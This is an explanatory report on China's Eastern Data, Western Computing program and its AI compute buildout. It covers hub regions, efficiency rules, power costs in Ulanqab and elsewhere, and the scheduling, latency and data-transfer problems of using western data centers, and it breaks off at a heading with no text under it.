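# China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program and national AI compute buildout

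## What the program is, who runs it and what it requires

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is a Chinese state program, launched in February 2022, that steers new data centers into eight regions the government calls national computing hubs. At the time, most of China's data centers were in or near the rich cities of the east, where land and energy are scarce, while the inland north and west had plenty of both and little demand for computing. The program was originally meant to send part of the east's data inland for processing. It covers more than its name suggests, since four of the eight hubs are themselves populous regions with heavy demand. Since 2025, officials have also used it to coordinate the country's AI computing capacity, or compute.

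### What a data center does and how officials measure it

A data center is a building full of servers that store data and run calculations for users elsewhere. A signal covers roughly 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, and the equipment along the route adds delay, so a stock trader or a surgeon operating remotely needs servers nearby. Training an AI model can happen far away because the machines work for weeks on data stored beside them and no user is waiting. Backups and overnight analysis of company records can also run far away. For inference, which means running a finished model for its users, the acceptable distance depends on the use. Another 20 milliseconds matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, but it may matter a lot for a factory robot.

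Chinese policy assesses data centers by a few measures. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers. Cooling and other overheads use half a kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour of computing at a PUE of 1.5, and a fifth at 1.2. The Beijing municipal government's official glossary, *名词解释*, defines rack occupancy (上架率) as the number of racks in use divided by the total. Compute utilization, the share of installed capacity that is busy, shows whether the servers are doing useful work, which PUE and rack occupancy do not.

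The standard unit of computing capacity is the EFLOPS, or 10^18 calculations per second. The Beijing municipal government equates one EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or two million laptops. Local officials often count in petaflops, or "P", and 1,000 P make one EFLOPS.

An EFLOPS figure means little without its number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. FP16 is less precise but much faster, and AI models tolerate the lost precision. Nvidia rates its A100, an AI chip from 2020, at 19.5 trillion calculations per second in standard FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16, a sixteenfold difference on the same chip. Shenzhen's compute plan, the *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, sets a separate 2025 target for each format: 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose compute in FP32, 25 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" (智算, compute on AI chips) in FP16, and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing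 in the still more precise FP64. These targets can't be meaningfully added together because their formats differ. Many announcements omit the format. An (2026), in *甘肃获批建设国家算力互联互通区域节点*, put the hub in Gansu province at more than 215,000 P, or 215 EFLOPS, without giving one.

### From "new infrastructure" to eight hubs

The program grew out of "new infrastructure", an investment policy that Beijing promoted in 2020. Data centers were one of the policy's seven fields, according to Li's *数据中心给千行百业注入新动能*. At the end of that year, four central bodies proposed a nationwide integrated system of data centers, according to Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. They were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning ministry), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Energy Administration.

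The decisive document, the *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (hub plan), followed in May 2021. Liu (2021), an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, gave its number as 发改高技〔2021〕709号 and said it was dated May 24 and published two days later. In it the ministries named the eight hub regions and used the phrase 东数西算 for the transfer of work between them. They approved the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia in December 2021 and the other four in February 2022, when Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the overall layout was complete.

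Officials justified the program by pointing to a mismatch between demand and resources. About 80% of the data centers in use were in provinces with major internet exchanges and in the first-tier cities around them, according to Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). Sun Wei, an NDRC official, told Xinhua that shortages of land and energy threatened the growth of data centers in the east. Sun compared the program with the South-to-North Water Diversion Project and the transmission of western electricity to the east, and Xinhua also compared it with the west-to-east gas pipeline.

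The comparison shows the program's political rank better than it explains how the program works. The older projects move a resource to the people who need it, while this one sends computing work to where the electricity is and returns the results. Computing capacity is also less interchangeable than water, because a job written for one type of chip may not run on another. Some jobs cannot be moved at all.

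For that reason, the ministries divided the work by urgency in their 2021 hub plan. They gave the inland hubs background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup for the whole country. They expected the populous hubs to serve users who need fast responses, in fields such as finance, telemedicine and the industrial internet.

| Hub | Clusters | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Quick-response work for the region |
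| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone (Shanghai, Suzhou, Jiaxing); Wuhu | Quick-response work for the region |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Quick-response work for the region |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu (Chengdu area); Chongqing | Quick-response work for the region |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Work from all over China that can wait |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Work from all over China that can wait |
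| Gansu | Qingyang | Work from all over China that can wait |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Work from all over China that can wait |

A cluster is the area inside a hub where large data centers are supposed to gather. The ministries allowed up to two clusters in each hub that spans several jurisdictions and one in each single-province hub, for a maximum of twelve. They approved ten, six of them in the populous hubs. Huld counted three eastern and five western hubs, because Chengdu and Chongqing are in western China. The split is four and four if the hubs are grouped by demand, as the ministries did.

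For the populous hubs, the program mostly means moving data centers out of the big cities. Zhangjiakou, for example, is in the hills northwest of Beijing, and Shaoguan is in northern Guangdong. China Daily (2022) described a gradual move of data centers away from large cities in developed regions. A company can therefore comply with the policy without sending any data to a western province such as Gansu.

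AI had almost no place in the program's original design. The ministries mentioned it only once in the 2021 hub plan, listing inference among the work for clusters close to users. The plan does not mention training, which suits the remote hubs best.

### The requirements

The formal requirements come from three sets of documents. The first is the hub approvals of 2021 and 2022. The second is the set of opinions that five central bodies issued in December 2023 (发改数据〔2023〕1779号), which Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) presented as the plan for carrying the program further. In 2024 came the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centers that put the main targets in one place. Taken together, a developer or a local official had this checklist for the end of 2025:

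- PUE: no higher than 1.2 for data center projects in the hubs, and no higher than 1.25 for new or expanded large data centers elsewhere. The earlier approvals had set 1.25 for the four populous hubs and 1.2 for the four inland ones.
- Rack occupancy: an average of at least 65% in the clusters and 60% across the country. A city whose data centers have run for over a year and are less than half full should in principle plan no new cluster or large data center.
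- Green power: more than 80% of the electricity of new data centers in the hubs.
- Location: at least 60% of the country's new compute in the hub regions.

Huld translated the 65% figure as an "availability rate", meaning the share of time a data center is operational. The figure almost certainly measures rack occupancy, because no commercial data center could stay in business if it were down a third of the time.

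Some of these requirements are easier to enforce than others. An official can check a single project's PUE and reject the project if it is too high. The green power rule also applies to single projects, and Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, observed that the rule's official wording had hardened from "strive for" to "ensure". The 60% target is a national statistic, so no single project can violate it. The target also doesn't by itself move computing west, because a new server hall in Wuhu, a few hours from Shanghai, counts as much as one in Qingyang.

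In September 2026 the industry ministry tightened the limits further, setting a PUE below 1.2 by 2030 for new large facilities nationwide, according to CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). This is roughly the standard already set for the hubs.

### Who decides

The NDRC holds most of the authority. Under the Chinese government's 2024 plan, it leads the energy review of new data centers, in which officials check a project's efficiency and its plan for renewable power. It also leads work on electricity prices that would charge inefficient data centers more. The National Data Administration, created in 2023 under the NDRC, oversees the nationwide computing network and the data market. The industry ministry oversees the telecom operators and sets technical rules. In 2026 it named 17 regional nodes for linking compute, and An reported that the three state telecom operators will run Gansu's.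 The National Energy Administration handles the power supply, including the dedicated lines from wind and solar plants described in People's Daily Overseas Edition's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026).

Provinces do the detailed work, typically through a leading group, a committee of senior officials from several departments. Under the 2021 hub plan, each hub region had to name the departments responsible and send the four central bodies a construction plan covering sites, sizes and entry standards. In return, the ministries offered projects inside the clusters help with energy quotas, the official allowances for energy use. Regions outside the hubs could keep building for local needs.

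Gansu turned the program into provincial rules. Its 2022 *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* confined new large data centers to the Qingyang cluster until the end of 2025. "Large" meant at least 3,000 standard racks, or about 7.5 megawatts at 2.5 kilowatts a rack. The measures also barred cities and counties from offering cheap land or tax breaks to new data centers outside Qingyang. Local governments usually rely on such incentives to attract data centers.

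Provincial governments sometimes back computing projects outside the program's eight official hubs. In its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), for example, the Chongqing municipal government backed a computing base in energy-rich Xinjiang.

In 2025, three years into the program, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the data administration ordered a national survey of compute, which suggests that the government still lacked a reliable count. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed the order on to local operators in its *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). Operators had to report what they had built or planned as of March 31, including rack occupancy, green power, the number of chips and the share of those chips made in China.

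### From building data centers to coordinating compute

The program's purpose shifted as AI became the main reason to build. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through industry, public services and government. The opinions called for better coordination of AI compute, with a role for the program's hubs. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the analyst Paul Triolo listed the plan's compute measures, including clusters at the national hubs, work toward very large groups of AI chips, state support for renting compute, and joint siting of data centers and green power.

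Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in the same forum that the plan is mainly meant to reduce waste. Local governments had raced to build data centers to meet digital targets, often with little regard for the grid or actual demand. In Schaefer's reading, the plan would pool compute nationally, move organizations onto large public clouds and reassert central control over where capacity goes. Schaefer attributed the change to American export controls, reasoning that if China cannot buy enough advanced chips, it has to get more from those it has.

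China's ministries were worried about wasteful building before the U.S. chip controls made the problem more urgent. Their 2021 hub plan, issued more than a year before the broad restrictions of October 2022, warned against a rush to build and asked for better scheduling of compute between regions. The controls made poor planning more harmful. An empty data center in 2021 wasted a building and some ordinary servers, but a badly placed AI data center now ties up chips that a Chinese AI company could be using.

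The network's political priority rose again in 2026. On May 9 a State Council meeting ranked computing networks alongside water and electricity, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*. A July newspaper feature, *织就算力一张网* (2026), described the problem of "compute islands" that regions had built for themselves to differing standards. Also in July, the NDRC and the energy administration required planners to design new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

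It is less clear whether large projects now also need approval from Beijing. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) relayed rumors that regulators, including the NDRC and the industry ministry, had circulated guidance limiting the types of data centers local governments may build. A national approval rule and any threshold for it in racks or megawatts are therefore unconfirmed. Gansu's 3,000-rack threshold determines where a large project may go within the province, not whether it needs approval from Beijing. When the Beijing company Sinnet proposed investing more in an AI data center at Horinger in September 2026, its filing, *关于对和林格尔智算中心项目追加投资的可行性报告* (2026), listed approval as the first risk, ahead of construction, financing and finding customers.

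## Choosing sites, securing power and paying for construction

A developer with approval still has to choose a location, secure electricity, raise money and find a tenant. These tasks affect one another. Cheap power attracts tenants, for example, and a signed tenant makes it easier to borrow.

### Location and the price of electricity

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, has become a favorite of China's AI companies. Its average temperature is 4.3°C, so outside air can do much of the cooling. It is about 350 kilometers from Beijing, and a signal makes the round trip in 4 milliseconds. Alibaba Cloud's local manager, Wang, said the low power price was the most decisive factor, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Wang also sees training moving west for cheap energy and inference moving east to be near users, Caixin Global's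 *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reported.

A site running 100 megawatts (MW) of computers all year would draw 150 MW at a PUE of 1.5 and 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2. The difference comes to about 263 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put Ulanqab's lowest rates at around 0.35 yuan (5.2 U.S. cents) per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the lower PUE would cut the annual electricity bill from about 460 million yuan to 368 million, saving about 92 million.

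The savings from moving somewhere cheaper are harder to estimate. Wang told Caixin that a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center saves 5 billion yuan a year on electricity in Ulanqab. Such a site uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the claim implies a price of roughly 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour elsewhere. That price may be right for Beijing, since Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) relayed a report that data centers in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital, pay a third of the Beijing price. But ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumed an average of 6 U.S. cents per kilowatt-hour for Chinese industry. At that price, the saving is closer to half a billion yuan a year.

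Estimates of how much electricity matters overall also seem to conflict. The NDRC justified the program partly on the ground that electricity can be 70% of a data center's operating costs, according to Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They set against it ChinaTalk's own estimate of about 5%. Both figures can be right, because the lower one includes the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's estimate covers a 400 MW AI data center in China over three years:

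| Cost over three years | US dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI servers | 4.2 billion | 60% |
| Construction | 2.4 billion | 35% |
| Electricity | 350 million | 5% |
| Staff | 33 million | Under 1% |

Excluding the servers and the building, electricity makes up about 90% of costs. China Mobile's AI data center in Hohhot is a real example of the planners' 70% figure. It spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses, according to city publicity cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

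The 5% figure depends heavily on ChinaTalk's assumptions. ChinaTalk spreads the full cost of the building over only three years and assumes the chips then need replacing. If the chips last longer, electricity's share rises.

Even at 5%, electricity can decide where a data center goes, because a Huawei server costs about the same in Ulanqab as in Shanghai. But a site with cheap power may still cost more overall if its grid connection is slow. If ChinaTalk's $4.2 billion of servers lose their value evenly over three years, they lose about $117 million a month, so leaving them idle for three months costs as much as three years of electricity.

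### Pairing data centers with wind and solar plants

China's energy planners now plan for computing demand and its power supply together. The five-year energy plan of June 2026 repeatedly mentions "computing power" where the previous plan mentioned data centers, according to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Carnegie China. The plan also promotes green direct connection (绿电直连), a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant to a user, which the previous plan never mentioned. The July rule on designing data centers together with renewable projects takes the same approach.

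The data center company Centrin Data has such a connection in Ulanqab. A 16-kilometer line carries power to its data center from 300 MW of wind and solar plants, with 45 MW of storage to smooth the supply, according to Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. Centrin expects to use 848 GWh a year from these plants. The 100 MW example would need almost exactly that much at a PUE of 1.2, and a quarter more at a PUE of 1.5, to get 80% of its electricity from green sources, as the program requires.

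The data center keeps its grid connection because the output of Centrin's wind and solar plants varies. The 300 MW of plants supply only about 97 MW on average, and the storage can deliver less than half of that. On a still night, most of the electricity has to come from the public grid.

Ma argues that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus renewable power. The largest clusters are in regions with high curtailment, where wind and solar plants could generate more power than the grid takes. Ma also points to China's surplus of solar panels, whose export has caused friction abroad. Using more of them at home would ease that friction.

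The location evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers would choose windy regions for their cheap power even if Beijing had no such aim. The two surpluses also need different remedies. A data center can reduce curtailment by buying power from existing wind farms, whereas building its own wind farm creates demand for turbines but does little to reduce curtailment at existing farms. Servers run day and night while curtailment comes in bursts, so data centers can use only part of the surplus power without storage.

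A data center can also report a high green share while using coal power. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) explained that developers may meet the 80% requirement by buying green certificates instead of building a direct line. The certificates show that a renewable plant generated the power somewhere, but the data center may have been running on coal at the time. Envision, an energy company building in Ulanqab, told Global Times that 67% of the area's electricity comes from wind and solar. Much of the rest presumably comes from coal, since Inner Mongolia is a major coal producer.

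Water also limits building in Inner Mongolia. The region bars data centers from using groundwater for cooling, according to People's Daily. VNET, which builds and rents out data centers, told the newspaper that its Ulanqab site cools with outside air for nearly ten months of the year and uses reclaimed water when it needs water, though the company has an interest in saying so. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raised doubts about whether the boom is sustainable in a drought-prone area.

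### Ulanqab: what companies have signed and what they have built

Ulanqab belongs to the Horinger cluster, although the city of Hohhot lies between it and much of the cluster's original construction. By the end of 2025, Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan, according to Caixin. Zhang reported that by late October 2026 developers had signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan (about $104 billion) in Ulanqab's high-tech zone.

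Signed investment is a poor measure of what exists. Developers had built 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 (64%) were operating. Some of the others were probably too new to have servers yet. Nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 more projects.

Electricity use is a better measure of activity because it is metered. People's Daily reported that Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals an average draw of about 1 GW across the city's computing industry.

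A campus's planned capacity can far exceed what has been built, as at Envision's Galaxy campus. When it opened in August 2026, Global Times called it China's largest AI computing park and described it as complete. Envision gave its planned capacity as 2 GW, with room for a million AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September. Its report, *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026), describes a first phase of 120 MW surrounded by a construction site and forecasts up to 800 MW of computing load by the end of 2027.

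Tan and colleagues were still impressed. Envision had built the first phase within a year at a fifth of American costs, and it supplies the campus from its own wind farms over its own power line. It had also designed all four phases for two internet companies, which removes much of the risk that the halls will sit empty. Returns on such projects are low, but a data center gives Envision a customer for its turbines and batteries.

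DeepSeek, the AI developer, reportedly wants to add 1 GW of computing capacity in Ulanqab, as much power as all the city's data centers together now draw on average. Bloomberg attributed the plan to unnamed sources, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). DeepSeek would build its own facility and rent extra capacity from others, with at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The sources did not know which chips it would use. A DeepSeek job advertisement naming Ulanqab supports the reported location, but not the size.

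Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to make an independent estimate of the computing load at VNET's campus. It put the load at 221 MW in four operating buildings and projected 700 MW in late 2027. Epoch named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible user but marked this as speculation.

Power could become scarce even here. Officials told People's Daily that the land around a new industrial park in Ulanqab could hold 10 GW of wind and solar plants, generating more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would run about 3.4 GW of data centers around the clock, which wouldn't be enough for ByteDance's possible expansion alone. The company was in talks to add 5 to 6 GW in the city, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the trade outlet Bianews in *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026).

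### Gui'an and the other sites

Gui'an, a development zone in the hills of Guizhou, was attracting data centers long before the program. The province began courting them in 2013, and Tencent, Huawei and Apple became its best-known early tenants, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Apple needed a place to store its Chinese users' data under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. Gui'an's early success with storage shows that remote sites can attract customers, but it is weaker evidence that they can attract AI training.

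The local benefits are hard to judge. In The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), residents told Agence France-Presse that data centers had brought a better road and jobs close to home. Researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute, pointed out that Guizhou's economy grew 7.4% a year over the past decade while its wage growth was the second lowest in China. Data centers employ few people once construction ends. ChinaTalk assumed 500 staff for a 400 MW facility and considered that high.

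Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in the country. DSET ranked it 30th among Chinese provinces in 2024 for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP, where a higher number means a heavier burden. Data centers can't account for all of the debt, because the province also borrowed for other infrastructure. But a province that gives up revenue to attract an industry with few permanent jobs may struggle to recover that revenue.

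Zhangjiakou had an easier start because it is next to Beijing. Alibaba opened a large facility there in 2016, and Tencent and the landlord Chindata followed. Zhangjiakou was Alibaba's largest base until AI demand led the company to shift construction to Ulanqab. Shaoguan is meant to take some of the load off Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Developers signed 30 large projects there in May 2022, according to 中国证券报 (2022). Builders in the Chengdu-Chongqing hub have customers nearby in two of western China's biggest cities. The computer maker Sugon was finishing a data center in Chongqing in June 2022.

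Wuhu, in Anhui province, serves the cities around Shanghai. Sinocities described a park there for online games, animation and film, but Huawei has since built one of China's largest AI data centers in the city. Cottier and Bye (2026) judged in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that only Huawei's Wuhu site and VNET's in Ulanqab were likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus. A model that runs in Wuhu may have been trained elsewhere, because developers can copy a finished model to any site with suitable chips.

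Xinjiang and Qinghai have no hub, yet Ma expects more data centers in both because they have large wind and solar bases and high curtailment. They would be a better test than Ulanqab of whether cheap power can outweigh distance. Shanxi is also outside the hubs, but its cool climate and proximity to Beijing have already attracted Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance.

### Who pays and who rents

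The government's contribution looks small beside the total investment. By the end of June 2024, it had directly invested more than 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) in the eight hubs, which had prompted more than 200 billion yuan in total investment, according to China Daily's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024). The hubs had more than 1.95 million racks. About 63% were in use, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WKZO.

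At the launch, the NDRC thought the clusters could draw $63 billion a year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China has spent $6.1bn building data centers in the past two years*. These totals amount to less than a quarter of that pace. In April 2022, an NDRC official had already attributed more than 190 billion yuan of investment to 25 new projects, as Yicai Global's *China New National Data Center Clusters Spur Investment of Over USD29.8 Billion* reported. That figure almost certainly included the full planned cost of projects that had barely begun, since investment can't have nearly stopped for the next two years.

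Companies do most of the building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses SemiAnalysis's mapping of more than 1,000 facilities to put China's data center capacity at over 24 GW. The state telecom carriers, which dominated the market in the 2010s, still own a third of that capacity. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu both build and rent data centers. Their combined capital spending reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they took in.

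ByteDance, the largest tenant, occupies nearly 5 GW, about a fifth of the national total, and rents almost all of it. The capacity it is reportedly discussing in Ulanqab would roughly double what it has in China. Its size gives it a great deal of influence over where landlords build. It also creates a risk for them, since they may struggle to fill a hall designed for ByteDance if the company changes its plans.

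The main weakness of the early western sites was a lack of tenants. In 2021 only about 33% of racks in the northwest were in use, against 50% nationwide, according to 中国证券报. Building for a named customer, as Envision did, is much less risky than building first and looking for customers afterward, as some local governments did.

### Has computing moved west?

Irene and Nick say the data center industry mostly hasn't moved inland. They say new capacity has gone chiefly to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, and the western sites mainly serve their own thinly populated regions. Everlyn and colleagues, writing two months later, say that policy and AI demand are moving the industry inland. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups counted different things at different times.

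| Source | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Irene and Nick | Ranking of provinces published in 2025 | Seven of the top ten are in the east |
| China Daily | Computing capacity in May 2026 | Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of the national total |
| The Star, citing BloombergNEF | Projects in the pipeline, September 2026 | More than half are in the north and northwest |
| Everlyn and colleagues | More than 1,000 facilities, September 2026 | The industry is moving inland |

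The 2025 ranking, from a research institute under the industry ministry, describes what existed before most of the recent boom. Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. The ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps between provinces are. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that the north and northwest lead in planned construction but still have a much smaller operating fleet. It expects the region to become China's largest source of computing capacity by 2028.

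Inner Mongolia's share of China's data center buildings or electricity use is probably smaller than its one-seventh share of computing capacity, because nearly all of its capacity is on AI chips, which score far higher in petaflops than ordinary servers.

Construction has also continued near the eastern cities. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 100 billion yuan computing park planned for Dongguan, near Shenzhen, and a 5 billion yuan data center in Jiashan, on Shanghai's border. Irene and Nick correctly note that most existing capacity is in the east and that builders favor the edges of big cities, but they are wrong to treat the western sites as merely regional, because the campuses in Ulanqab serve some of China's largest AI companies.

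The shift west has so far been mainly to Inner Mongolia. Ulanqab's success owes a lot to its location, less than two hours from Beijing by train. Developers can therefore infer much less from it about the prospects of Qingyang or Zhongwei, which have cheap power but no comparable city nearby.

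## Connecting the hubs and putting their machines to use

A data center in Ningxia is useful to a coastal company only if the company can find available machines there, get its data to them and run its software on them. Suppose a manufacturer in Shanghai wants to train a model on 100 terabytes of factory video and hopes to save money by using the Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia.

### Finding free machines

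The manufacturer could start with a scheduling platform, which lists compute from many data centers and assigns users' jobs to it. The central government has two. The NDRC and the National Data Administration are building one for the national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), their plan to run the country's data centers as a shared pool. By the end of March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million petaflops of AI compute, about 72% of the national total, according to CGTN (2026). The industry ministry backs the other, the China Computing Platform, which had more than 10,000 registered companies and 2,000 products by September, according to Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026).

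Computing power described as "connected" is mostly just monitored. By August the NDRC's platform covered 1.45 million petaflops and more than 20 scheduling operators had joined it, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), but officially it was still a trial platform. Monitoring shows officials where the chips are, but it alone doesn't let anyone send jobs to them, because the chips belong to telecom operators and cloud companies with their own customers.

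City platforms are closer to a marketplace. In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and telecom regulator issued a call for partners, the *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Suppliers must put their machines under the platform's scheduling system, report the type and amount of compute they have, and commit to stable service. Users rent compute or call models through the platform. Officials review each application, and partners that deliver results may receive public money. Only organizations established in Shanghai can apply, so a Zhongwei data center would presumably need a Shanghai company to offer its machines.

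The call sets no prices. Suppliers usually quote prices per server per month for large training jobs, and per card-hour (one AI chip for one hour) for smaller training jobs and inference, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a survey by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute.

Chongqing's municipal government wants to standardize compute as a product and offer more ways to price and order it. Its 2026 plan would raise the city's schedulable AI compute from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 100,000 in 2027, some of it from Xinjiang over a new backbone link. The number of companies using compute is also supposed to grow from 2,000 to 10,000, which is harder than buying chips because the city has to persuade customers.

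Reported sales on these platforms have been small. CAICT reported that the platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, listed 3,555 petaflops of computing capacity from 20 data centers, about 15% of it from outside the city. The platform had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of compute.

### Distance and delay

A round trip over 1,000 kilometers of fiber takes about 10 milliseconds, excluding switching delays. Zhongwei is roughly 1,650 kilometers from Shanghai in a straight line, so even a direct cable would give a round trip of more than 16 milliseconds.

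MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set the government's main targets for these links. The delay between important computing sites should be at most 1 millisecond within a city and 5 within a hub. Between clusters, it should be at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which would allow the manufacturer about 25 milliseconds for a round trip. By June 2026 China had more than 70 transmission channels linking hubs and other key regions, according to Guo's *全国一体化算力监测落地* (2026).

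Reports differ on whether an older latency target of 20 milliseconds has been met. CAICT considered it basically met between the hubs by early 2025, but many western data centers missed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, a July 2025 summary of Reuters reporting. Both can be true if the backbone is fast but some data centers have poor connections to it.

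Qingyang seems to have a direct link that its eastbound data doesn't use. In 2022 China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reported that the city was already connected directly to the internet backbone at Xi'an, about 255 kilometers south. But according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, data heading east from Qingyang first goes west to Lanzhou and only then to Xi'an. The detour adds roughly 600 kilometers, or 3 milliseconds each way.

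Training can tolerate any of these delays, and so can most AI services. CAICT put the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text chat, 100 for spoken conversation with a robot and 200 for generating images or video. The model's computing time may use up part of that allowance. Still, these limits would allow more work to be done in the west than the engineer Wu Hequan proposed in 中国电子报 (2022), which was to put training, rendering and backups in the west and inference in the east.

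Some official claims about latency are too optimistic. Guo (2026), in *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”*, reported a one-way delay of 3.5 milliseconds between Hohhot and Beijing and suggested that high-frequency traders could rely on it. They almost certainly couldn't, because they compete over microseconds and put their servers beside the exchange.

### Moving the data

Moving the manufacturer's video is a bigger problem than the delay. A 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) line carries 125 megabytes a second, so sending 100 terabytes takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days, even at full speed.

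| Line | Time to move 100 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 9.3 days |
| 2.5 Gbps | 3.7 days |
| 10 Gbps | 22 hours |
| 400 Gbps, a full backbone channel | 33 minutes |

Hanso put the rent of a private 1 Gbps line at about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of a job's total cost. If the manufacturer has to pay for a whole month, moving its video costs 1,600 yuan per terabyte. A company that kept the line full all month could move 324 terabytes at about 500 yuan per terabyte.

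This rent can easily cancel the savings from cheap electricity. If power costs 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and 0.9 in the east, roughly the gap that Alibaba Cloud's manager in Ulanqab implied, a job must draw about 400 kilowatts around the clock before the savings cover the rent. About 40 large AI servers draw that much. If eastern power costs only about 0.4 yuan, ChinaTalk's average for Chinese industry, the job must draw more than 4 megawatts. A small manufacturer can't spread the cost of its lines over hundreds of megawatts as ByteDance can.

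It would help if customers could pay for extra speed only when they need it. Dong, Dong and Ma (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, describe efforts to offer elastic bandwidth, which a customer can raise for a short time. A day at 10 Gbps would be enough for the manufacturer. It could also send the video by courier on a few hard drives, but that wouldn't suit a factory that produces new data every day.

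Getting the result back is easy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in FP16, which the 1 Gbps line can carry in 19 minutes.

### Matching software to chips

The manufacturer probably wrote its training program for Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's Ascend chips use a different system, CANN. To move the program to Ascend, engineers have to replace the parts that depend on CUDA, check that the results still match, and retune the program for speed. Tom's Hardware suggested that a national platform may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would leave it with several separate pools of hardware.

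At a more basic level, data centers may run different operating systems, and some have only ordinary processors, so a job written for AI chips may not run there. Hanso attributed part of the problem to a lack of national technical guidance for data centers that different owners built at different times.

China Mobile has solved part of this problem at its AI data center in Hohhot. Guo reported that one software platform manages the center's roughly 20,000 AI chips from several makers. A scheduler can then send each job to chips that suit it. Splitting one training job across different brands is harder, because the chips must exchange results constantly and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.

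### What runs across the network

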